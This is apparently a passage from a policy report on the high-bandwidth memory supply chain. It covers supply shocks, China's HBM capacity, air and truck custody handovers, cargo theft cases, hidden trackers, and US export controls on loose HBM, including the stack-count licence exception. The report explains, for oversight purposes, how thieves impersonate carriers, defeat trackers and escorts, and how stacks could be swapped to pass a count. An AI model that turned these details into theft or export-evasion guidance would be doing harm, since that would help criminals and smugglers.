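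The union then planned an 18-day strike from 21 May. Samsung started preparing a week earlier by feeding fewer new wafers into its lines and favouring HBM over cheaper products, according to Korean press reports in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026). Stopping a plant suddenly can ruin the wafers inside. Analysts expected the strike to cut global DRAM supply by 3–4%, and stocks covered only four to six weeks of demand. Samsung and the union reached a deal hours before the walkout, and members later approved it (Jin (2026), in *Samsung's unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal*). The wafers that Samsung held back in May would have become finished dies around September, so its preparations may still have reduced output.

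Micron faces a similar dispute. In the autumn of 2026, 99% of voting members at its Taoyuan union backed a strike over bonuses but set no date. Business Today's *How a labour strike in Taiwan chip fab* quotes a Counterpoint analyst who says the plant makes a third of Micron's output. He traces the demand for bonuses to South Korea, where SK Hynix and then Samsung agreed to share profits with their workers.

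In June, SK Hynix's second fire in less than two weeks disrupted operations at Cheongju and forced thousands of workers to evacuate (Tsai, 2026, *Second fire in less than two weeks*). After a series of fluorine leaks at chip plants, the South Korean government began safety inspections at 25 chipmakers (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix fluorine leaks trigger safety inspections*). Many of the accidents at Cheongju followed the opening of M15X, while the company was rushing to increase HBM output (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix Cheongju plant accidents raise HBM expansion safety concerns*). These reports don't include a figure for lost stacks, but the company's record revenue in the following quarter suggests that the loss was small.

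The war between the United States and Iran disrupted the supply of helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Qatar produced just over a third of the world's helium in 2025. DW reports that Iranian attacks then halted most of Qatar's natural gas production, which also stopped production of helium, a by-product. South Korea was badly exposed because it had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar, according to a press report that TrendForce cites. Samsung and SK Hynix said their stocks would last several months (The Star's *Middle East tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* (2026)).

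The war lasted 106 days, uncomfortably close to "several months". *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock* (Chen, 2026) reports that suppliers of gases and other materials ended the war with depleted stocks and asked the memory makers to cover their higher costs. The suppliers would have had less in reserve for a second shock soon afterwards.

### Why more supply takes years

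When demand for memory rises, prices rise long before output does. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, but makers shipped only about 4% more bits, according to Counterpoint data cited by 조 in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*.

The main reason is that new plants take years to build. TrendForce reports that a plant typically takes more than three years from the start of construction to its first wafer shipments. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, says that it takes four to five years to get extra wafers. Small disruptions can add to the delay. In June 2026, a strike by South Korean concrete drivers held up work on chip plants (Chen, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*, 2026). Today's production therefore reflects old guesses about demand. The analyst Jim Handy puts the lag at two years (*AI spending binge puts Samsung,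 SK at risk of memory price collapse*, The Korea Times, 2026).

HBM also competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter, but revenue from DDR, the standard memory for PCs and servers, rose 500%. Memory makers can now earn a great deal without making HBM. According to IDC (2026), the big producers are also holding back volume to protect their profits.

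Chey said in March 2026 that wafer supply was more than 20% short of demand and would not catch up until around 2030. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, gave the same date in August. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports an estimate that HBM supply will meet only 60% of demand at the end of 2027. It also says that makers would have to raise output by 12% a year to close the gap and will probably manage 7.5%. These figures can't refer to the same gap, because two years of growth at 7.5% instead of 12% would leave output only about 8% short. The growth rates may cover all memory while the 60% covers only HBM, but the 60% figure needs some caution either way.

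### Contracts, and the chance of a glut

Buyers have responded by booking supply years ahead. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *SK Hynix says memory shortage will last through 2030* (Ganglani, 2026). The company also says its output is effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes demand still under negotiation.

It is hard to judge how firm the contracts are. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* reports that neither Korean company discloses specific terms and that both say volumes and delivery dates can change. Nvidia says it can cancel or reschedule some of its commitments before it places formal orders. Price floors, advance payments and penalties discourage customers from leaving, as does the fear of losing a place in the queue. Counterpoint Research warns that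 in a shortage, customers may also order the same memory from two suppliers and later cancel one order. Double ordering would make order books overstate demand.

Handy expects the boom to end when the large cloud companies slow their spending because AI demand fails to justify it. Memory makers' gross margins could then fall from above 80% to near zero in about two quarters. New plants could make the fall worse, since Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028.

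The research firm SemiAnalysis recently cut its forecast of 2028 HBM demand by about 30%, measured in bits. It still expects demand to grow every year and spending on AI processors to rise 21% in 2028, to $758 billion, which suggests a slowdown more than a collapse. The 2030 forecasts also deserve some skepticism, because they come from executives who sell memory and benefit when customers hurry to sign contracts. A shortage through 2027 seems likely, since few large plants can open before then. Whether it lasts longer depends mostly on how much the cloud companies spend.

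Whether memory is scarce or in surplus affects custody. In a shortage, a customer is waiting for every stack and will complain if it doesn't arrive, but smugglers can also charge more. A seller with unsold stacks and thin margins has more reason to accept a questionable buyer.

### How far China has got

CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 4% to 10% in a year, mainly by selling ordinary DRAM to Chinese customers. Its share then slipped to 9%, and the company is much further behind in HBM. In February 2026, AI Frontiers reported that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. It was reportedly skipping a generation to develop HBM3, which would leave it three to four years behind the leaders. Huawei has announced its own HBM, which CXMT may manufacture.

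AI Frontiers' best guess was that Chinese companies could produce about 7 million "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. It assumed eight stacks per chip and that 70% of the packaged chips would work. The arithmetic fits stacks, not dies:

600,000 chips × 8 stacks ÷ 0.70 ≈ 6.9 million stacks

Seven million single dies would make only 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 working chips. The difference matters to anyone using the estimate to judge how much memory Chinese chipmakers still need from abroad.

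Seven million stacks of 16 to 24 gigabytes each would equal 3–4.5% of the world total that TrendForce forecast, which is roughly the share not supplied by the three big companies. The estimate of seven million looks optimistic because CXMT would have to move from second-generation HBM to large volumes of HBM3 within a year. AI Frontiers itself calls the figure highly uncertain.

Equipment may hold CXMT back further. It prints its circuits with stockpiled machines from the Dutch company ASML and also depends on American and Japanese toolmakers. According to one analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, it would struggle to expand and to reach newer generations. Engineers can print finer patterns with older machines by making several passes per layer, but this is slower and causes more defects, and a defect rate that is acceptable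 in phone memory can be far too high for stacked memory.

Counterpoint's analysts say CXMT will join the top three memory makers and that only the timing is uncertain. They may be right about DRAM, but success there wouldn't guarantee success in HBM. Samsung fell short in HBM for much of 2025, despite having far more experience than CXMT and unrestricted access to equipment.

### Few sites to watch, few to lose

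HBM is unusually easy to monitor because production and demand are both concentrated. The three big makers turn dies into stacks in a small number of towns, and KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, expects Nvidia, Google and AMD to account for 88% of HBM demand in 2027. An inspector who could compare the three makers' sales records with those three customers' purchase records would cover most of the world's trade in loose stacks.

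The same concentration makes supply fragile. If SK Hynix stopped production for three months, the world would lose about an eighth of a year's HBM, assuming its share of output is close to its 50% share of revenue. Samsung and Micron could not fill the gap quickly, because their lines are already full and customers may first have to qualify their stacks. One industry source told The Korea Herald that buyers can diversify their processors but can't avoid HBM (*As Intel challenges Nvidia, Korean memory-makers tighten HBM pricing power*).

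More plants would reduce the danger, and governments are paying for some of them. The United States has granted $458 million towards the Indiana site. Each new plant adds a site to inspect and more shipments to track, as dies cross an ocean before being stacked. This extra work is modest if the same three companies run the plants and keep the records. A large Chinese producer would be a much bigger problem for monitoring, since its stacks could go straight to Chinese chipmakers without appearing in those companies' records or in another country's export statistics.

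## How memory and servers are shipped and guarded

Many of the HBM stacks made in South Korea are flown to Taiwan for packaging. In November 2026 the Bank of Korea described Taiwan as the link between South Korean chipmakers and American companies (The Korea Times, *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain*, 2026). Taiwan takes about 20% of South Korea's chip exports, up from 9% in 2022, and 28.6% of its memory exports, according to the bank's figures (Financial News, 2026).

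South Korea's chip exports reached $63 billion in November, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026). If Taiwan's share held, about $12.5 billion of that went there. In the whole first half of 2024, memory exports to Taiwan came to $4.26 billion, which Gulf Today's *Koreas memory chip exports to Taiwan up 225 in H1* (2024) already reported as a huge increase. Much of the growth since then comes from higher prices. By weight, South Korea's chip exports fell 11.9% in the year to April 2026, according to TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026).

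The trade ministry's November figures can't show how much HBM was shipped because they don't list it separately, as Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) points out. Half of South Korea's memory exports still go to China, so a diverted batch of HBM would not stand out in the figures.

Weight doesn't help much either. The customs category that includes HBM was worth $78,752 per kilogram in the spring of 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *Korean export data shows DRAM and NAND prices are rising fast*. A bare HBM4 stack weighs about a quarter of a gram, judging by its size and the density of silicon, so at that rate it would be worth about $20. But Bernstein's estimates put Samsung's and SK Hynix's combined HBM revenue at $16.3 billion in the third quarter, and TrendForce's forecast implies about 26 million stacks a quarter for the whole industry. That works out to more than $600 per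 stack. Either the customs category includes many cheaper chips, or the weights include packing material.

At $600 each, $10 million worth of stacks weighs about four kilograms without trays and boxes. One person could carry it.

### From a Korean plant to a packaging plant in Taiwan

Air freight is virtually the only option for chips because they are sensitive to humidity and vibration, according to *AI-driven semiconductor supercycle fuels logistics boom* (2025), apparently a repost of a Korean news article. The article also reports that FedEx opened a direct route between South Korea and Taiwan in July 2025, with seven flights a week.

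The table follows an example shipment on "free carrier" terms, under which the buyer bears any loss once the seller hands the goods to the buyer's chosen carrier. Under other contracts, the risk passes to the buyer earlier or later. The buyer may be the chip designer, in which case the packaging plant holds memory stacks it doesn't own.

| Handover | Next holder | Who bears a loss | Document | What people count |
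|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing bench to loading dock | Memory maker | Memory maker | Packing list and invoice | Stacks, by tray and batch |
| Dock to truck | Forwarder or its trucking company | Buyer, from here on | Cargo receipt | Boxes or pallets |
| Truck to Korean air terminal | Terminal operator, then airline | Buyer | Air waybill and export declaration | Boxes or pallets, and total weight |
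| Aircraft to Taiwanese air terminal | Terminal operator, under customs control | Buyer | Import declaration | Boxes or pallets, and total weight |
| Terminal to packaging plant | Trucking company, then the plant | Buyer | Delivery receipt | Boxes or pallets |
| Loading dock to receiving bench | Packaging plant | Buyer | Goods-received record | Stacks, by tray and batch |

Only the shipper and the packaging plant count stacks. The forwarder, the airline and the terminals count boxes and accept the shipper's description of the contents. If the packaging plant finds 500 stacks missing, nobody can tell from the paperwork whether they disappeared in Taiwan or South Korea, or never went into the box. The missing stacks would weigh about 130 grams, too little to notice when an airline weighs a pallet.

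Customs officers also work mainly from descriptions of the goods. South Korean exporters file their declarations through UNI-PASS, an online system that Incheon International Airport's *Establishing the World's First 100% Online Customs Clearance System* presents as the fastest in the world. Fast clearance reduces the risk of theft because goods spend less time in a warehouse, but it depends on exporters describing the goods honestly.

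Airlines pay for very little of a loss. The Montreal Convention, the main treaty on international air cargo, limits an airline's liability to 26 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit) per kilogram, worth less than $40, unless the shipper declares a higher value and pays extra. Airlines commonly set similar limits in their own terms for flights outside the treaty. Whoever bears the risk therefore needs separate cargo insurance, and the insurer has a strong reason to ask how the goods will be guarded.

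### Why inspectors leave the packaging closed

The resin in a chip package absorbs water from the air. When the packaging plant heats the part to melt its solder, the water turns to steam, which can crack the part or split its layers. JEDEC and IPC, an electronics trade association, publish a joint standard for preventing this. The maker dries the chips and seals them in a moisture-barrier bag with a drying agent and a card that changes colour if the air inside becomes humid.

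Once the plant opens the bag, chips with moisture rating 3, a common one, can spend up to 168 hours in a room at no more than 30 °C and 60% relative humidity. After that, the plant has to bake them dry again. These rules apply to packaged chips in general, and a memory maker may set stricter ones for HBM.

Static electricity is the other danger. A person can carry a couple of thousand volts without feeling a spark, but less than a hundred volts can damage a sensitive chip. The damage may not show up until months later. Makers therefore pack the chips in conductive trays and shielding bags, and anyone who handles the chips has to wear a grounded wrist strap or use similar protection.

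An inspector counting loose stacks at an airport would need a dry room, a grounded bench, fresh packaging and someone trained to handle the parts. The buyer might still reject the batch or retest it, since one bad stack can ruin a finished AI chip.

X-rays may make it possible to count the memory stacks in a tray without unpacking them, as factories already do with small electronic parts. An image wouldn't show whether the stacks work or whether they come from the batch on the label. A sealed bag doesn't prove which batch they came from either, since anyone with a bag sealer and a label printer can make a new one.

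### From the assembler to the data centre

A finished rack is much easier to count. It can weigh over a tonne, and both the rack and its servers have serial numbers. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Rubin chips contains 576 HBM stacks, which nobody has to count separately as long as the chips are genuine and intact.

Many servers travel first by air. Shipments of AI hardware and chips from Taiwan, South Korea and Vietnam to North America were growing at double-digit rates in July 2026, according to Cello Square's *August 2026 Global Air Freight Market* (2026). The next table starts at an American assembler that sends a rack by truck, under terms that make the seller bear the risk until the truck arrives.

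| Handover | Next holder | Who bears a loss | Document | What people count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test floor to loading dock | Assembler | Assembler | Packing list | Racks, servers and serial numbers |
| Dock to truck | Trucking company | Assembler, with a claim against the trucking company | Bill of lading | Crates and the seal number |
| Truck to a transfer yard or warehouse | Yard operator or second trucking company | Assembler | Transfer receipt | Trailers or crates |
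| Truck to data centre | Data centre operator | Buyer, once the crates are ready to unload | Signed proof of delivery | Crates, the seal number and visible damage |
| Unpacking and switching on | Data centre operator | Buyer | Acceptance record | Serial numbers and working parts |

A freight broker often arranges the trip by finding a trucking company, sometimes through an online marketplace called a load board, and never handles the goods. Under US law, the trucking company is normally liable for the full loss unless the shipper agreed to a lower limit. But a small company may have only about $100,000 of insurance per load. A top AI rack costs far more, about $3 million according to Overhaul, a company that sells freight monitoring, cited in Finance.ua's *У США викрали обладнання для ШІ та дата-центрів на понад $100 млн*.

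Transfers are a weak point because one company may drop off a load before the next is ready to receive it. In July 2025, Ceva Logistics, one of the world's largest logistics companies, delivered a trailer of AMD chips and Apple products worth about $15 million to a smaller carrier's lot in Reno, Nevada, after hours, when nobody was there. The lot reportedly had no fence or guards. Thieves attached their own tractor to the trailer and drove away, and a manager found it gone the next morning. HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist* describes security footage of the theft. A rule against leaving a trailer without a signature would have taken a few hours of a driver's time.

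### Seals, certificates and trusted companies

ISO 17712, the international standard for mechanical seals on freight containers, divides seals into three classes by strength. The strongest class includes the steel bolts on container doors, which must withstand a pull of at least 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of a tonne. Each seal has its own number, which the shipper writes on the transport document. The recipient checks that number against the seal before cutting the bolt.

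An intact seal with the right number is good evidence that nobody has opened the door since it was sealed. But a dishonest warehouse worker can load dummy servers and then seal the door correctly. Thieves can also take the door off its hinges, fit a copied seal, or steal the whole trailer. Air cargo often travels on pallets under plastic and netting, with no door to seal, so shippers rely on numbered tape and tamper-evident labels.

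The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry group, publishes security standards for warehouses and trucks. The warehouse standard has levels A to C and covers features such as fences, alarms, cameras and entry controls. The trucking standard has levels 1 to 3 and covers locks, tracking and driver training. An auditor can find a missing fence or a broken alarm much more easily than an employee who sells delivery schedules. Certification also doesn't protect a load if the certified company passes it to an uncertified one.

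Thieves seem to know delivery schedules. In December 2024, $7 million of Nvidia chips disappeared from a warehouse in Burlingame, California, the day before they were due at the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors later charged six men with that burglary and several other burglaries. SFist (2025) notes that the crimes appeared to show a deep understanding of technology companies' deliveries.

Customs authorities run trust programmes for companies that meet their security requirements. The American one is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, and South Korea and Taiwan run similar schemes for "authorised economic operators". Officials vet a company and its procedures, then inspect its goods less often. The vetting can expose poor controls, but the reduced inspections remove some of the few occasions when an outsider might look inside a box. A trusted forwarder can still come under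 investigation for diversion.

These are all general freight standards, so they don't show which ones a particular memory maker requires for HBM, or whether it requires something stricter.

### How thieves pass as the trucking company

Shippers of expensive goods usually vet the trucking company by checking its federal registration, insurance and safety record. These checks catch companies that have no licence or insurance, but not criminals who use a real company's identity.

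The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how thieves use hacked companies to steal cargo. They first send a broker or trucking company a fake link that gives them control of its computers. They can then post fake loads on a load board and infect the companies that respond. They change a hacked company's contact details in the federal register so that queries go to them, then use its account to bid on real shipments. They hire a driver, who may not know about the crime, and give him altered papers with a new destination. Accomplices move the goods to another truck and sell them.

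Other groups have bought reputable trucking companies to use their names. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) reports that such purchases became less common in the second quarter of 2026, while fraud through hacked email accounts stayed steady. Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, also reports that computer equipment worth several million dollars often travels as ordinary dry freight. A thief may therefore need only convincing paperwork to steal it.

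A man posed as the driver of a Texas-bound load at a shipping company in Salt Lake City and stole 40 server racks and more than 100,000 memory modules, worth about $31 million in total, according to Techstrong IT's account of a Washington Post report. The racks can't have been top AI racks, because 40 of those would cost about $120 million.

The FBI advises shippers to confirm each pickup through a second channel and to photograph the driver, his licence and the truck's plates. A call to a number already on file might expose an impostor. Photographs mostly help the police after a theft, though a driver who expects to be photographed may be deterred.

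### Trackers, sensors and escorts

A GPS tracker reports its own location, which may differ from the cargo's. The fake driver in Salt Lake City had agreed to let the company track his phone, but the signal stopped about an hour outside El Paso. In another case, thieves stole server parts worth about $10 million on their way from California to Texas. Investigators found that someone had apparently faked the coordinates in the tracking app (IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* summarises the case from an NBC News report).

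A tracker that the driver doesn't control is more useful. In June 2026, one inside a trailer of stolen copper wire led investigators to a truck yard near Chicago. The thieves had replaced the trailer's Alabama licence plate with a stolen Indiana one, but the tracker kept transmitting. The yard's owner then pointed the investigators to a second trailer, which held about $1 million of stolen data-centre equipment (Kundu, *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*). Nobody seems to have tracked the second trailer, so its recovery was partly luck.

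Other sensors record what happens to the crate. A light sensor inside a closed crate can show when someone opened it, unless they worked in the dark. A shock sensor records drops and hard knocks, which can damage solder joints and cooling pipes. DHL's *How Do You Manage Semiconductor Logistics Volatility and Security in 2026?*, a marketing article, also advertises sensors that monitor the conditions around sensitive wafers. None of these devices can identify the contents, so they would not detect a crate of dummy servers that was handled gently and never exposed to light.

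An escort vehicle protects against roadside attacks and can report a truck that leaves its route. In 2026, according to WIRED, thieves used other cars to disable the private escorts of two shipments of data-centre hardware from Silicon Valley. One driver rear-ended an escort and fled, and another spun an escort off the road with a manoeuvre that police use to end chases. The trucks kept driving and disappeared. Investigators believe the truck drivers were involved, and both thefts used carrier registration numbers that had recently changed hands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*.

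Two freight security specialists confirmed these two incidents to WIRED, but five law enforcement agencies couldn't. NBC later reported two thefts by the same method, one of them of a $13 million load whose escorts included off-duty police officers. Both outlets relied on the same private investigator, Gerardo Pachuca, so they may be describing the same thefts.

If the driver works for the thieves, an escort has to be able to stop the truck as well as follow it. A second escort would help but would cost more. Armed guards don't always prevent theft. BSI, a British standards and consulting company, cites the September 2025 hijacking of a guarded truck carrying general freight in Mexico.

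The last safeguard is inspection on receipt. The data centre's staff check the seal, count the crates to find missing goods, compare serial numbers and switch on the servers to find empty cases or dead parts. A copied serial number can still pass, so some chips also have a cryptographic identity. Inspection can't recover a load that never arrived or control what the owner later does with the hardware.

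### What the theft figures cover

The FBI estimates that thieves took nearly $725 million of cargo in the United States and Canada in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. The FBI doesn't name a source, but *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the same total to Verisk's CargoNet service, which collects reports from companies and police, so the two figures are probably the same estimate.

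Sources disagree on the number of thefts and the value stolen. The FBI says that confirmed thefts rose 18% in 2025, while Rogelberg reports that Verisk's incident count fell from 3,854 to 3,594. Dividing the total loss by the FBI's average of $273,990 per theft gives about 2,650 thefts, so Verisk's larger number presumably includes failed attempts and other crimes. HotHardware cites a value of over $1 billion for 2024, more than twice what the FBI's growth rate implies.

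Verisk recorded 677 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, 26% fewer than a year earlier, but losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million. Verisk attributes the increase to a few multimillion-dollar thefts. These figures cover all cargo, including food and metal. Verisk lists business computing equipment among the main targets but doesn't give a separate total for it.

For AI hardware alone, the estimates come from news organisations and security companies:

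| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million recovered | Copper wire and data-centre equipment near Chicago, June 2026 | Cook County Sheriff's Office |
| More than $2.2 million recovered | Goods from three thefts, including $550,000 of server switches made for Meta, June 2026 | California Highway Patrol |
| More than $100 million stolen | Data-centre equipment in the US, June to October 2026 | NBC News |
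| More than $150 million stolen | AI hardware cargo, 2026 | Overhaul, a security vendor |

TechSpot reported the California recovery. The police figures are much smaller because they cover only goods that officers found. Overhaul has a commercial interest in a high estimate, though its figure isn't far from NBC's. A few large thefts could account for much of either total. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that one theft in Reno in 2026 was worth $38 million.

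None of these cases is described as a theft of loose HBM, and the stolen "memory" appears to be ordinary server modules. HBM may be well protected, or few loose stacks may travel on American roads, since most advanced packaging takes place in Asia. Companies also have little reason to publicise a theft.

Stolen goods usually sell at a steep discount, but US export controls have made AI servers an exception. Nvidia's DGX B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million on China's black market. Scott Cornell of TAPA's American branch estimates that six or seven out of ten stolen shipments, across all kinds of cargo, end up abroad. There is no public proof of where the stolen AI servers went. The price gap makes China a plausible destination, so better locks on trucks would also help enforce export controls.

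### Trackers hidden by US authorities

The US government has used trackers to find buyers as well as thieves. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to end up in China. Two people with direct knowledge said that only selected shipments under investigation were tracked, according to the Reuters text in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). The trackers were partly meant to help build cases against smugglers (Fortune, 2025).

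Five other people in the server trade told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Supermicro containing Nvidia and AMD chips. Investigators, or someone working with them, usually hid the devices in the packaging (Harapan Daily, *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*). *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that some were inside the servers. The five didn't know who had installed the trackers or at what point on the route, and Reuters couldn't establish how often the authorities used them. American investigators have tracked other controlled goods, including aircraft parts, this way for decades.

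A hidden tracker can reveal a diversion that doesn't appear in any of the paperwork, because it keeps reporting its location after the official delivery. But it is attached to the packaging or the server case, so a smuggler can leave a tracker in the packaging behind by repacking the servers, or a tracker in either place by removing the chips. Batteries also run out, and a metal case or a warehouse can block the signal. Trackers work best when investigators already suspect a particular buyer. They would be hard to use on every shipment, because smugglers would learn to search for them and honest customers would object to finding them.

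## How US export rules count memory stacks, and what got through

Since 31 December 2024, companies have needed a US licence to ship loose HBM to China, even if it was made in South Korea. The control depends on a measurement of the memory, who buys it and where it goes. For the slowest stacks only, it can also depend on a count of the stacks that come back, which resembles a chain of custody. Chinese companies had reportedly stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the control took effect.

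### What entry 3A090.c covers

The licence requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It added an entry called 3A090.c to the US list of controlled goods. The entry covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2, calculated as follows:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

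BIS set its limit on bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area. If it had limited bandwidth alone, a chip designer could have replaced each fast stack with several smaller, slower ones. That doesn't avoid a density limit, because two stacks that each have half the bandwidth and half the area have the same density as the stack they replace.

The next table uses Ma and Patterson's bandwidth figures, except for HBM2, where it uses the limit in JEDEC's first release. Some products are faster than these figures, so their bandwidth density is higher. Samsung's HBM4 base die measures 11 by 12.8 millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026). The areas for older generations are approximate because dimensions vary slightly between makers.

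| Generation | Bandwidth | Area | Density | Above 2, so controlled? | Below 3.3, so possibly exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 GB/s | about 92 mm² | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| HBM2E | 461 GB/s | about 110 mm² | 4.2 | Yes | No |
| HBM3E | 1,254 GB/s | about 121 mm² | 10.4 | Yes | No |
| HBM4 | 2,048 GB/s | 141 mm² | 14.5 | Yes | No |

Small errors in the stack areas wouldn't change most of these results. An HBM3E stack would have to cover 627 square millimetres, about five times its actual area, to fall outside the control. The result is consistent with BIS's statement that every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold.

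The last column refers to a licence exception for slower memory. HBM2 is the only generation in the table that can use it, but its later, faster version does not qualify. That version delivers 307 gigabytes per second, which gives a density of about 3.34, just over the limit.

The entry applies whether or not the memory follows a JEDEC standard, so it should also cover custom stacks. It excludes memory packaged with a processor if the finished chip's main function is processing. BIS considers the separate controls on those chips sufficient. A stack permanently attached to a simple interface die is still covered, because BIS treats the result as memory.

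### How the rule reaches memory made in South Korea

BIS uses a foreign direct product rule to claim authority over stacks that travel from South Korea to China without entering the United States. Mondaq's legal commentary *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that such a rule can cover an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if its design or production relied on American technology, software or equipment.

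Almost every chip plant meets that test. In a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS presumes that the maker of any integrated circuit used at least one tool that falls under American rules. The day after the announcement, South Korea's trade ministry said that most of the world's chipmakers depend on American technology and that the rule could have some effect on Korean HBM makers, though they could switch to forms of export that complied (KBS World's *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu chíp*).

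Exporters need a licence to send loose HBM to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. They also need one if they know, or have reason to know, that the memory is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore. An ordinary sale to a Taiwanese packaging plant needs no licence.

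BIS normally approves applications for recipients in China whose headquarters and parent companies are outside China, such as an American company's Chinese factory. It normally refuses the rest. In principle, a stack already in China also needs a licence before it passes to a new user, but American officials are unlikely to see the handover.

Exporters of controlled memory have to write "3A090.c" on the commercial invoice, so later holders can see that the goods are restricted. BIS also created a filing code for shipments that use the licence exception, in its *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). But companies enter that code in export filings made in the United States, so American customs receives no such filing when a stack goes directly from South Korea to China.

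### What changed up to December 2026

Most of the later amendments concern finished chips. In January 2025, a rule on chip foundries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) widened the definition of advanced DRAM to include dies with more than 3,000 TSVs, so that BIS's restrictions on Chinese memory plants would cover HBM production. A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of finished chips such as Nvidia's H200, so some HBM can now legally go there inside them.

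A rule of 19 November 2026 restricts chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule does not cover loose HBM and keeps the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists no change to the licence exception for HBM.

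A temporary general licence allows some restricted shipments when the finished goods are meant for use outside China. The terms are looser for HBM because some of it goes into consumer electronics. Buyers anywhere can use the finished product as long as it isn't itself a controlled computing item. The HBM permission expires on 31 December 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

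### A licence exception that works as a custody procedure

*License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, section 740.25 of the export regulations, lets a company ship some loose HBM to China without applying for a licence if it meets conditions covering most of the route from the memory maker to the chip designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the exception so that American and allied companies could keep using packaging plants in China for low-risk products.

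| Part of the route | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | Has its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country, with no ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country | Restricts the exception to companies BIS is more willing to trust |
| Memory | Has a density below 3.3 | Keeps faster memory under full licensing |
| Buyer | Designs the finished chip and buys the memory directly, with no distributor | Lets the exporter know who will receive the finished chips |
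| Transport | Goes straight to the packaging site; the only permitted go-betweens are freight forwarders and customs agents hired by that site | Reduces the number of companies that could divert the memory |
| Packaging site | Is not a plant in China or another embargoed country that also makes advanced chips | Keeps the memory away from plants that could put it to restricted uses |
| Finished chip | Stays below the performance limits for controlled AI chips, with some exemptions under the temporary general licence | Prevents the exception from supplying AI chip production |

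The January 2025 change widened the definition of advanced chips to include DRAM dies with many TSVs, so a Chinese plant that makes HBM presumably can't act as the packaging site.

If the company that runs the packaging site is headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, and has no ultimate parent in an embargoed country, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the named designer. The exception doesn't require a separate count.

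Any other site has to send the finished chips back to the exporter. The exporter counts the stacks inside them, compares the total with the number it shipped, and only then forwards the chips to the buyer. A Chinese-owned packaging plant can therefore package the chips but can't send them directly to the buyer. In both cases the exporter has to keep the confirmation as an export record and give BIS a copy on request.

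BIS treats a gap of more than 1% between the number of stacks sent out and the number in the returned chips as a red flag, its term for a warning sign of diversion. Until the exporter resolves the red flag, the finished chips can't go to their designer, and the exporter can't send more controlled memory to that designer or that packaging site. A few missing stacks can therefore hold up an entire order, which could be expensive for everyone involved.

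If the exporter can't resolve the red flag, it has 60 days from identifying the gap to report it to BIS. The report must contain:

- the date of shipment
- the quantities sent and returned
- the name of the recipient or the chip's designer
- the name and address of the packaging site
- the end use
- the steps the exporter has taken or plans to take to resolve the problem

If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspects something sooner, it can also withdraw an exception without notice, stop a shipment at any stage, or order the return of goods already in transit, under the general terms in its *License Exceptions*.

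This custody procedure has several strengths. It names the buyer and the packaging site in advance, limits who can handle the goods between them, and requires the exporter to compare what went out with what came back. The exporter also has a good reason to do this carefully, because it could lose the right to use the exception if its record is false.

The exception requires the exporter to match the number of stacks, but not to check that they are the same stacks. A dishonest plant could keep the original memory and fit inferior or salvaged stacks in its place. Electrical tests could catch a crude substitution, and batch records might catch a more sophisticated one, but the exception requires neither.

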